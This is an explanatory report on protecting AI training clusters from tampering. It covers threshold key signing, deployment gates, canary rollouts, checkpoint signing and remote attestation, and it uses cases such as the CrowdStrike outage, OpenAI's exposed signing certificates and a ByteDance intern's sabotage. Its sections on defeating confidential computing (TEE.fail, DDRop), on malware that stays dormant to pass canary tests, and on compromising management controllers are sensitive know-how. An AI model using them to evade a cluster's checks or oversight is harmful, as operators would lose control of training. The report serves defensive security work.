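If signing an update requires three of five employees' keys, the chance that an attacker steals enough of them is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single key. This calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which would be wrong if all five employees kept their keys in the same safe or used devices with the same flaw.

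A threshold also makes it possible to replace a key safely. If there are five holders, A to E, and B loses a key, the others write a new root file that lists a key for F instead. A server accepts the file only with three signatures from the old list and three from the new one. A, C and D are on both lists, so one signature from each of them meets both requirements. A server that has spent months in storage downloads every root file it missed and checks each against the previous one.

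An attacker who stole two keys could not approve anything, and the other three holders could remove the stolen keys in the same way. With three, the attacker could write a new root file listing only their own keys. TUF's specification advises assuming that such an attacker has already taken over the affected machines, and says recovering safely is nearly impossible.

Sigstore requires three of five keyholders to sign its root and targets files. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes a plan for the five to create their keys on hardware devices during a live broadcast. Two worked at Red Hat and the others at Google, New York University and Purdue University, so no employer had enough keys to act alone. Sigstore departs from TUF's advice by keeping the snapshot key online along with the timestamp key. A thief with both online keys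 could withhold updates for a while but could not approve a malicious file.

### Refusing to run unapproved software

An administrator can copy a program onto a server without using the update system. A deployment gate covers this case by checking every program when someone tries to start it. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the best-documented example, Google's own gate, as it stood in May 2024. Borg, the scheduler that runs Google's services, launches more than four billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

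At Google, at least one engineer besides the author normally has to approve a change to the code. An isolated build service then produces the program and a signed record of its sources. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against a policy written for that service. If the job complies, the controller gives it a certificate that the job needs to identify itself to Google's other services. Otherwise Borg does not start the job, even if the employee who submitted it has permission to run that service.

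The standard policy covers settings as well as code, so nobody can change a program's launch options without review. This matters for training because an employee could ruin a run by changing a single number, such as the learning rate. Changing the policy itself also requires review.

Google's gate also checks running jobs at least once a day and alerts their owners if a job no longer meets the current policy. An alert suits a 90-day run better than an automatic shutdown, since the policy may well change before it ends. In an emergency, an engineer can override the gate by giving a reason. The system then records the code and notifies the service's owners and the central security team.

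Google says human review before deployment does not suit some work, notably "iterative development of machine learning code". It uses alternative controls there but does not describe them. Researchers may try dozens of small changes in a day, and waiting for a colleague to approve each one would slow them badly. A sensible compromise is to let them run unreviewed code in small experiments that cannot reach the main run's checkpoints, and to apply the full policy to the main run. Google similarly allows development jobs to run with fewer controls if they have no access to sensitive data.

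The gate is also weaker for outside software. Google checks that an imported change is appropriate but often cannot apply the same review to every change by outside developers. For an open-source library, the gate may therefore confirm only that Google built the program from a known copy of the source code.

A policy can require separate signed approvals from the build service, the vulnerability scanner and the testing team. Lees and Chuvakin point out that an attacker who took over the scanner would still have to satisfy the other rules. They also recommend running a new gate in monitoring mode at first, so that it reports what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Google found that staying in monitoring mode left its operations team fixing problems instead of preventing them, so it now enforces the rules on new projects almost immediately. The operator of a training cluster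 could monitor during the last weeks of one run and start enforcing the rules with the next.

*Kube Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, notes that Kubernetes by default will download and run an image whether or not the company's own build system made it. Block added a check of signatures and attestations before Kubernetes admits a container. An operator that uses Slurm could put a similar check in the script that Slurm runs on each server before a job starts.

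### Updating a few servers first

In a staged rollout, an operator installs an update on a small group of machines, called canaries, and watches them before continuing. On the invented cluster, 1% is 160 accelerators, or 20 servers. The operator has to take the canaries out of the main training run and give them a test job, because all the servers contribute to every step and a driver that rounds numbers differently could affect the shared result. Watching them for 24 hours costs $7,680 in computing time, while a bad update that halted the whole cluster for a day would cost $768,000, so the test is worth the money if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing such a halt.

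Twenty canary servers are enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If an update gives each server a 10% chance of crashing each day, the chance that at least one of the 20 crashes in a day is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If each server's chance is 1%, that falls to 18%. On all 2,000 servers, the rarer fault would cause about 20 crashes a day, on top of the eight or so interruptions the run would have anyway.

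Malicious code can pass a one-day test by staying inactive for two days, and an attacker who knows the operator's schedule can choose a longer delay. Extending the test to a week would raise its cost to about $54,000 and delay every fix by a week. The code could also activate only in jobs that use thousands of accelerators, in which case a test on 160 would not trigger it.

Criminals already limit where their malware acts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that malware from the campaign that corrupted the TanStack packages would delete files only on machines that appeared to be in Israel or Iran, and then only one time in six. If 20 canaries in Israel each ran it once, the chance that at least one lost its files would be 97%, but canaries that appeared to be outside those two countries would have lost none. An operator should pick canaries at random from the cluster itself, because machines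 in a separate test laboratory may differ from the cluster in whatever trait the attacker uses to select targets.

### CrowdStrike and the reach of one update channel

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world. The incident shows how many machines a single trusted supplier can reach before anyone intervenes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), so the update affected an average of about 109,000 machines a minute.

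The update was a data file for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The file described suspicious behaviour and required Falcon to examine 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of a list in memory, which crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the mismatch earlier because previous files had accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon had never read it, and because the tool that checked new files was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 values would be there.

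CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages. Its own staff received them first, followed by early adopters, and cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the data files, so a customer that had chosen an older version of Falcon could still receive the faulty file within minutes. Since Falcon failed soon after loading the file, even an hour's test on a small group would probably have prevented most of the damage. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too and lets customers choose when to install them.

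Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file protected only the machines that had not yet loaded it. It took until 29 July for about 99% of its customers' Windows machines to come back online. The July fault did not affect Linux, which most training clusters use, but a cluster may have several tools that fetch their own updates as CrowdStrike's software does.

An operator should therefore list every program on the cluster that updates itself, including those that download only data or settings, and send their updates through the internal mirror. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024) says the company updates its security software's configuration files several times a day in response to new attack methods, so a seven-day waiting period would make them nearly useless. For security tools, trying each file on a few servers for an hour would be a more reasonable compromise.

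### OpenAI's signing certificates

An attacker who steals a supplier's signing key can make malicious software look genuine. OpenAI had to replace such keys twice in the spring of 2026. Both cases involved the certificates that identify its apps to macOS, and OpenAI has not disclosed that either involved its training clusters. The cases are still useful because OpenAI explained how the keys became exposed and why it did not revoke them at once.

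| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | A malicious release of the Axios library runs in OpenAI's signing job |
| 10 April | OpenAI discloses the incident and announces a replacement certificate |
| 8 May | Date set for revoking the old certificate |
| 11 May | An attacker publishes the malicious TanStack packages |
| 13 May | OpenAI discloses that repositories containing its certificates were affected |
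| 12 June | Date set for revoking the macOS certificate again |

On 31 March, an automated job that signed OpenAI's macOS apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) gives two causes. The job identified one of its components by a movable label instead of a fixed hash, and it had no waiting period for new packages. OpenAI concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the signing certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate became available to the job. It replaced the certificate anyway.

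The attack reached far beyond OpenAI. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines. Google linked the campaign to a North Korean hacking group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) from the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library.

OpenAI responded by phasing in waiting periods and provenance checks for new packages. When the TanStack attack came on 11 May, two employees' devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says those settings would have prevented the download. The malware used the employees' access to take credentials from some internal code repositories, which also held signing certificates for OpenAI's macOS, Windows, iOS and Android apps.

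The macOS certificate at risk in May appears to have been the replacement from April. OpenAI's April notice lists ChatGPT Desktop 1.2026.051 as the earliest release with the new certificate, and its May notice lists version 1.2026.118 as the last release with the certificate it was retiring. Replacing a key gives little protection if the company stores the new one where an ordinary employee's laptop can access it.

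OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted code deployment. It also hired an outside forensics firm and began re-signing all its apps with new certificates. It found no misuse of the old certificates, but scheduled the full revocation of the macOS certificate for 12 June, 32 days after the attack.

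### Why OpenAI waited to revoke

Computers are meant to stop trusting everything signed with a revoked certificate, including genuine software. If OpenAI had revoked its macOS certificate on 13 May, Macs could have blocked users from installing or opening genuine copies of ChatGPT that they had not yet updated. Delaying the revocation gave people a month to install versions signed with the new certificate.

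Apple's separate approval process, notarization, made the delay safer. Apple scans each submitted app for malware before approving it. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new approvals under the old certificate, so a fake ChatGPT app signed with a stolen copy would lack Apple's approval. macOS would then refuse to open the app unless the user deliberately bypassed the warning. OpenAI also checked past approvals for any it had not requested and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it found misuse.

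Revocation had already affected users. In May, heise online's *Alleged malware* reported that macOS was moving older copies of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas to the trash with a malware warning, probably because of the earlier incident. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one user wondered whether Apple and OpenAI were quarrelling. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios.

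Waiting was reasonable because OpenAI had no evidence of misuse and Apple could block most fake apps, but a criminal could still have persuaded people to bypass the warning.

The operator of a training cluster would face a similar problem if it revoked the key that signed its training image. The deployment gate would refuse to restart the run after the next interruption, which would come within about three hours on average. But the operator controls every server, so it does not need a month. It can stop the old key from signing anything new, check the key's past signatures against the build records, sign the known good images with a new key, and send that key to the servers through TUF. It can then revoke the old key, perhaps on the same day. The operator also has to find every rule that names the old key. After its own change, OpenAI told businesses that approve apps by certificate fingerprint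 to update their settings.

It is better to keep signing keys out of both build jobs and code repositories. A separate signing service can hold the key in a hardware device that never releases it, and sign an image only after checking its provenance. An attacker who took over a build job could not copy the key, but might still get the service to sign a malicious image. Sigstore instead uses short-lived certificates, which are meant to make revocation unnecessary, according to its *Security model*.

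### Signing and verifying checkpoints

The cluster loads a checkpoint every time training resumes, so checkpoints need signatures too. An attacker could alter a model at any point between training and use. Google (2025) describes a model as an "uninspectable collection of weights", so nobody could spot a harmful change by reading them.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a common format for signing models in 2025. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain that a signing program lists the hash of every file in a model, including its weights, settings and tokenizer (which divides text into the units a model reads), and then signs the whole list. To verify a model, the companion program *model-signing 1.1.1* checks the signature, recalculates each file's hash and compares the results with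 the list.

Signing a list of a checkpoint's files and their hashes gives more protection than signing each file separately. A large checkpoint may consist of thousands of files, one or more from each server. An attacker with write access to storage could replace some of them with files from an earlier checkpoint. Each old file would still match its own signature, but the set would not match the signed list. TUF's snapshot file prevents mix-and-match attacks in a similar way.

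The list alone does not prevent a rollback. A complete checkpoint from step 40,000 still has a valid signature when the run has reached step 90,000. If nobody noticed, loading it would waste about 45 days of computation, worth some $35 million. The operator should sign the step number along with the files and require approval before the run resumes from anything except the latest checkpoint.

The protection also depends on when a model is signed. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue just before publishing it. A customer can detect changes made after signing, but not changes made between training and signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training program itself obtain a short-lived certificate and sign the files automatically each time it saves a model.

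If the training program signs checkpoints automatically, malicious code inside it can sign them too, just as the TanStack malware used the release job's identity to publish packages. A separate signing service would keep the key safe, but its signature, like a hash, would not show how the cluster produced the weights.

Verification costs little. If checking a 10-terabyte checkpoint takes five seconds, doing so after each of the invented run's 700 interruptions would cost a total of about $31,000 in idle time. If a check fails, the restart tool should set the suspect files aside for investigators and load the newest checkpoint that passes. If checkpoints are saved hourly, going back one would cost another $32,000.

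## Checking chips, servers, firmware and facility controls

A server uses its own processor and firmware to verify the signature on a checkpoint. If someone has altered either, the server may accept a file it should reject. The operator therefore needs evidence that no one has tampered with the hardware, the software, or the power and cooling equipment that keeps the hardware running.

### From chip design to the rack

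Many companies handle a server before it reaches the cluster. The table follows it from the first design work to its first repair.

| Stage | What someone could alter | Who has access | Best chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Circuits, including design blocks licensed from other firms | Engineers at the chip maker and its suppliers | The chip maker's own reviews; the buyer has almost none |
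| Chip manufacture | Circuits, or the secret keys stored in the chip | Factory and packaging staff | The chip maker's tests |
| Server assembly | Extra or substituted parts | Contract manufacturers | Inspection on arrival |
| Factory firmware | Code on any component | Server and component makers | Reinstalling firmware; measured boot |
| Shipping and storage | Anything a person can reach with the case open | Carriers, warehouse staff, state agencies | Seals, custody records and inspection |
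| Installation and repair | Memory, cards, cables and firmware | Technicians and contractors | Control of spare parts; remote attestation |

Altering a chip's design affects every customer who buys the chip, and any of them could discover the change. Tampering with hardware during shipping can target one buyer, and is the best documented method. A 2010 US National Security Agency document leaked by Edward Snowden describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, adding implants and sending it on.

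The evidence for tampering during assembly is much weaker. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon, and an investigations firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The Bloomberg story does not establish that anyone has used such an implant, but one is technically possible, so the buyer should look for it.

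### Buying, shipping and inspecting

The first check is the choice of supplier, although the buyer of an AI cluster has little bargaining power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that only a few companies sell the main components. A buyer who needs NVIDIA's accelerators can still choose who assembles the servers, who supplies the memory and drives, and who transports the equipment. The buyer can also purchase directly from the maker, since every reseller adds another warehouse where someone could tamper with the hardware.

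Certification can help with this choice. *Strengthening ICT Supply Chains* (Regan, 2026) recommends SCS 9001, a standard that covers supplier assessment and component tracing. Regan works for the industry association that publishes the standard. A certificate is evidence that a supplier has good procedures, but it can't rule out that someone opened a particular shipment.

The supplier can ship servers in crates closed with numbered seals and send the seal numbers and the servers' serial numbers separately. Everyone who takes charge of a crate signs a custody record. A skilled attacker may be able to replace a seal, so an unexplained two-day gap in the record deserves as much attention as a broken seal. Some makers also provide a signed list of the parts in each server, which software can compare with the parts it detects. This comparison reveals a swapped network card but not an added chip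 that does not identify itself.

On arrival, staff can open a server, photograph the boards and compare them with a reference unit. X-rays can show parts hidden under others. Inspecting all 2,000 servers of the invented cluster this closely would take a long time, so the operator might pick 100 at random. If an attacker had altered 20 servers, the sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one. If the attacker had altered only one, the chance would be 5%, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the change. One server may be enough for sabotage, because every server contributes to each training step.

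### Installing known firmware

Before a new server joins the cluster, the operator can overwrite its firmware with copies obtained directly from the manufacturers and checked against their published hashes. This removes most malicious firmware added in the factory or in transit, but not changes to the chips themselves.

In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware in the management controllers of HPE servers that blocked firmware updates while falsely showing administrators that they had succeeded. An operator who suspects a server can get around this by connecting a separate device to the memory chip that stores the firmware, then reading and rewriting the contents directly. This is slow, so it makes more sense for the inspected sample than for every server.

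Secure boot keeps unapproved firmware from running. When the server starts, a small program that nobody can change checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. These checks can't stop an attacker who has a signing key that the server accepts. In 2024 the security company Binarly found that hundreds of computer models, including some servers, relied on a test key from the firmware company AMI that was labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The secret half of the key had leaked, so anyone who had it could approve malicious start-up software for those machines. Buyers should check which keys a new server accepts and replace any test keys.

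Measured boot records what the server loads without blocking anything. Each piece of firmware calculates the hash of the next piece before running it and adds that hash to a register in a protected chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software cannot write to the register freely. It can only replace the old value *R* with a new one:

*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old) followed by *h*)

Here *h* is the hash of the next component and *H* is the hash function. If the second component to start is malicious firmware, the first has already recorded the malicious firmware's hash. The malicious firmware can add more values, but it can't find any that would return the register to the expected result.

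TPMs also run software that can have flaws. In August 2026 AMD published a bulletin about flaws in its TPM code, but TechSpot reports that fixes had been available for months. An operator who waited for the bulletin before updating would have kept running the flawed code during those months.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets a server prove to another machine, the verifier, what firmware and software it has loaded. On the invented cluster, the verifier could be a small group of well-guarded machines that control which servers may join a training run.

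The process depends on a root of trust, a part of the chip that nobody should be able to change after manufacture. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how this works on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can use it. That processor signs reports with a second key, which a series of certificates links to the chip's built-in identity.

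As the server starts, measured boot collects the hashes, called measurements. The verifier then sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The protected hardware signs a reply containing the challenge and the measurements. Without the challenge, an attacker could record a good reply, install malicious firmware and then send the recorded reply again.

The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the chip maker and confirms that nobody has revoked them. It also confirms that the reply contains the right challenge. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of approved versions. The chip maker supplies these for its firmware, and the operator calculates them for its own software. If every check passes, the verifier can send the server the keys that decrypt the training data and the latest checkpoint.

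The processor and the GPUs sign separate reports. A server with eight GPUs would produce at least nine, so a full restart of the example cluster would produce 18,000. If one report in a thousand failed for a harmless reason, such as a missing reference value for a new firmware version, staff would have 18 failures to investigate. Idle time would cost $32,000 an hour, so they would be tempted to switch off the check. Keeping a few dozen spare servers ready would let the run restart while they investigated.

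### What attestation leaves to trust

Attestation can show that a GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA released, but not that the firmware is harmless. If NVIDIA's firmware contained a hidden function, its hash would still match the reference value. NVIDIA keeps the firmware closed, and Gu and colleagues found that public documents explain little about what several security processors do. The operator also has to trust NVIDIA to protect the keys behind its certificates, because anyone who stole them could make a counterfeit device pass attestation.

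Measurements are usually taken when a program loads, so they can miss later changes to it in memory, such as those fast16 made. Measured boot might have recorded fast16's driver, but only if the operator measured drivers as well as firmware.

A server with genuine firmware could pass attestation despite unsafe settings if the reference values cover only code. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes two research teams that used memory errors in older NVIDIA cards to take control of the whole computer. The attacks worked only if a feature that limits which memory a device can reach was turned off in the computer's firmware, as it was by default. Operators should therefore include such settings in the reference values.

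A valid report may also come from a different machine than the one receiving the data. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem is worse for a customer renting machines it has never seen. An operator with its own building can record each server's key, rack and network port when it arrives, and investigate any reply from an unexpected place.

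### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses encryption and access controls in the chip to protect data while a program is using it, even from the administrators of the machine. The program runs in a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares the hardware. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs, but this requires a processor with one of these technologies. The program's owner uses remote attestation to check the virtual machine before sending it any secrets.

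NVIDIA's design addresses some of the threats that most worry training operators. According to Gu and colleagues, it assumes an attacker who may control the host's operating system, install other firmware on a GPU or unplug it. The design is not meant to keep the machine available, so an administrator could still halt a run. It also can't stop an engineer with permission to change the training program from putting harmful code inside the protected machine.

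*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both.

Confidential computing slows training substantially. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on one eight-GPU server with the protection on and off. Training slowed by 10–13%, while answering users' requests slowed by about 1–3% when they configured the software well. The arithmetic was hardly affected, and almost all of the training slowdown came from encrypting the results that GPUs exchange.

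Taking 10–13% longer would add 9 to 12 days and $6.9 million to $9 million to the invented run. The true figures could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which a run on 2,000 servers would need constantly. Confidential mode also disables detailed timing and profiling tools, since these could leak protected data. Engineers use these tools to find out why a run is going wrong, so an operator who turns on confidential mode to make theft harder could also make sabotage harder to diagnose.

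### Attacks that need a hand on the server

Since 2025, researchers have defeated these protections several times with cheap devices that sit between a memory module and its slot. These attacks all require control of the server's main software and physical access, usually for a few minutes.

The Battering RAM attack, published in autumn 2025, worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers believe rogue cloud employees, technicians or police could carry it out, as could someone who tampered with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and worked on DDR5, the type in current servers. It read protected data and extracted attestation keys, which the researchers used to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running work on a GPU outside the protected environment.

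TEE.fail could only read memory, but an attack from September 2026 can also corrupt it. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a device from $159 worth of parts that makes a server keep using out-of-date data. The processor can confirm that the data is encrypted but cannot detect that it is old. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to make a virtual machine they controlled produce a valid report with the measurements of a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. An optional, stronger mode of TDX blocks some of the attack, but not the forged report.

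Chip makers have mostly replied that their products were never meant to stop such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position that these attacks are out of scope, and Intel has explained that its method of memory encryption cannot protect against them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another attack. AMD also considered the physical attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* out of scope, but it released fixes for several generations of processor from December 2025.

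Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to protect against. He is right in the case of a developer that rents its cluster, because the cloud provider's technicians are among the people it wants protection from. The vendors' position is easier to accept for an operator that owns its building, because it can lock and film the racks and check the memory slots of any server that someone has opened. Better hardware may eventually help, but the tamper-resistant chips described in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* in November 2026 are specialised chips from AMD's Versal range, not processors for data-centre servers.

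Guarding the racks does not stop an attack that uses only software. *Mior* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, in which someone who controls the host machine interferes with its start-up so that critical memory protections are never set up. The attacker can then read and change a protected machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Operators should therefore treat a valid report as one piece of evidence and keep restricting who can administer the host.

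### The management controller

Administrators can restart a server and reinstall its software remotely through its baseboard management controller, which keeps working when the main computer is off. Security software on the main computer can't monitor what the controller does. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium showed that malicious controller firmware could stay on a rented cloud server after one customer left and affect the next customer.

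The most serious recent flaw was in MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw let an attacker skip the login and take full administrative control. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* rates its severity 10.0, the highest possible score. The Hacker News (2025) lists the HPE Cray XD670, a server built for AI training, among the affected models.

According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, an attacker with this access could replace the server's firmware, make the server restart endlessly or damage it permanently by raising its voltage. An attacker who reached other controllers on the same network could do this to thousands of servers. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells firmware security, so it has an interest in making the danger sound severe, but these abilities follow directly from what the controllers are for.

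AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025, but operators had to wait for each server maker to adapt it. On 25 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, the first in a management controller. CISA did not identify the victims. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to act.

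CISA listed the flaw as exploited 106 days after AMI released its fix. An operator who started a 90-day run on 11 March and postponed the update until the run ended would have finished 16 days before the listing. The delay would still have been risky, because attackers may have used the flaw well before CISA confirmed it. Updating every server at once would cost the hypothetical cluster around $50,000 in idle time, while a day of endless restarts would cost $768,000. For a flaw this severe, an immediate update is worth the money if it has more than about a 7% chance of preventing one such day.

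A fix can also be incomplete. In September 2025, Binarly reported two flaws in Supermicro's management controllers that could let an administrator install malicious firmware despite the signature check. One bypassed a fix Supermicro had released in January. An attacker would first need administrative access to the controller, which the MegaRAC flaw gave on other makers' servers.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management network and treating it as one of the most sensitive parts of a cluster. Censys warns that network controls offer little protection once an attacker has taken over a server's management controller. That is true for that server, but network controls can still protect the others. Controllers rarely need to communicate with one another, so the switches can let each one contact only the central management machines. An attacker who takes over one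 controller then can't easily reach the others. The operator should also turn off the internal connection between the main computer and its controller where possible, since malware in a training job might otherwise attack the controller from inside the server.

### Spares and repairs

A server that passed every check on arrival may contain different parts a month later. If technicians replaced a part after a tenth of the hypothetical run's roughly 700 interruptions, about 70 new parts would enter the cluster after the original inspection.

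Each spare part should go through the same steps as a new server, from the custody record to the installation of known firmware, before anyone needs it. Otherwise, technicians will be under pressure to skip the checks while the training run is on hold. A new GPU or processor has a different built-in key, so remote attestation can detect the replacement. The verifier should refuse the new key until the repair record explains the change. Memory modules and cables are harder to track because they do not normally sign anything, which is one reason attackers may find memory modules attractive.

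Parts that leave the building are also a risk. A drive may hold a piece of a checkpoint, so the operator should encrypt every drive and destroy failed ones. If a supplier repairs a board and sends it back, the operator should check it as it would a new board.

### NVIDIA and the alleged backdoors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US proposals to track chips and said that, according to US experts, NVIDIA had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors or give others any way to control them remotely.

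Outsiders can't determine by inspection whether a backdoor exists, because so much of the firmware is closed. The allegation suited China's policy of encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, and NVIDIA had sales to protect when it denied the claim. Although the allegation isn't enough to assume a backdoor exists when none has been demonstrated, it is a reason to monitor the network connections that a cluster's GPUs and drivers try to make.

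The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, called for location checks on advanced chips sold abroad so that the government could detect smuggling. The original bill did not require a way to switch chips off, although one of its supporters, Representative Bill Foster, had also proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting. Location checking has advanced further in practice than disabling chips. In December 2025, NVIDIA said it had built optional software that could report the location of customers' chips.

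One method checks a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a signed challenge. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive faster than light allows. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from another place.

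Location checking adds one more program to the training cluster's software that communicates with the outside world. Remote disabling would be far more dangerous, because anyone who stole or misused the command could halt every accelerator in the cluster. NVIDIA argued similarly in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. The security argument is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in avoiding such a requirement.

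### Cooling, power and building controls

A cluster also stops if it loses power or cooling. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on CME Group's futures exchanges for about ten hours. That was an accident, but someone who took over the cooling controls could cause the same kind of failure.

Data centres' power, cooling and fire-suppression systems run on industrial controllers, small computers that operate valves, pumps and switches. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that data centres buy the controls for these systems from a small group of vendors whose own supply chains are hard to examine. A flaw or a malicious update at one vendor could therefore affect many sites. In 2022 the security company Armis showed that some of APC's backup power supplies accepted altered firmware over a network, and its researchers used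 such flaws to make one device smoke.

Attackers have already reached similar equipment at two US utilities, though neither attack affected an AI data centre. In November 2023 a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over controllers at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run the system by hand. The American Security Project says water systems that supply data centres use the same families of controller. It also describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that spent ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. US agencies believe the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict.

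There is less evidence of destructive attacks on data centres. In 2024 hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data centre used by Russian military and energy companies, but this is the attackers' own account. In March 2026 drones struck three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of AI work. A state that only wants to stop a cluster, and is willing to attack openly, may not need to tamper with firmware.

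Software inside the cluster can also strain the power supply. The American Security Project warns that attackers could use job scheduling to change a facility's demand by more than 100 megawatts, enough to endanger the local grid. The invented cluster is too small for that, because its servers would draw 28 megawatts in total if each drew 14 kilowatts, about the maximum for a DGX B200. A sudden swing of that size could still trip the site's own equipment, so the operator should limit how quickly jobs can start and stop.

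The best-known case of physical damage through industrial controllers is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that changed the speed of Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing staff normal readings. A data-centre operator can guard against false readings by installing temperature sensors that are independent of the building-control system and wiring them to shut the servers down directly. The building controls should have their own network, with no route from the training cluster or the office, and suppliers should be able to connect for maintenance only when a staff member opens the link. Staff should practise running the cooling pumps by hand, because during an attack they may have to disconnect the controllers while the servers are still hot.

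## Limiting what one insider can change

An engineer with permission to edit the training program can ruin a run without compromising a supplier, forging a signature or tampering with a server. The operator's best protection is to arrange the work so that nobody can change the run alone and undetected. AI agents now do much of that work, so they must have the same limits.

### The ByteDance case

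In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media described an intern sabotaging AI training at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. According to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024), ByteDance confirmed that in August it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models, and called rumours that the incident involved 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

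An internal notice in November alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports that a Beijing court accepted the company's lawsuit on 25 November. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. At $2 per accelerator-hour, $1.1 million would pay for about 375 accelerators running through June and July, so the damages claim fits a much smaller incident than the rumours described.

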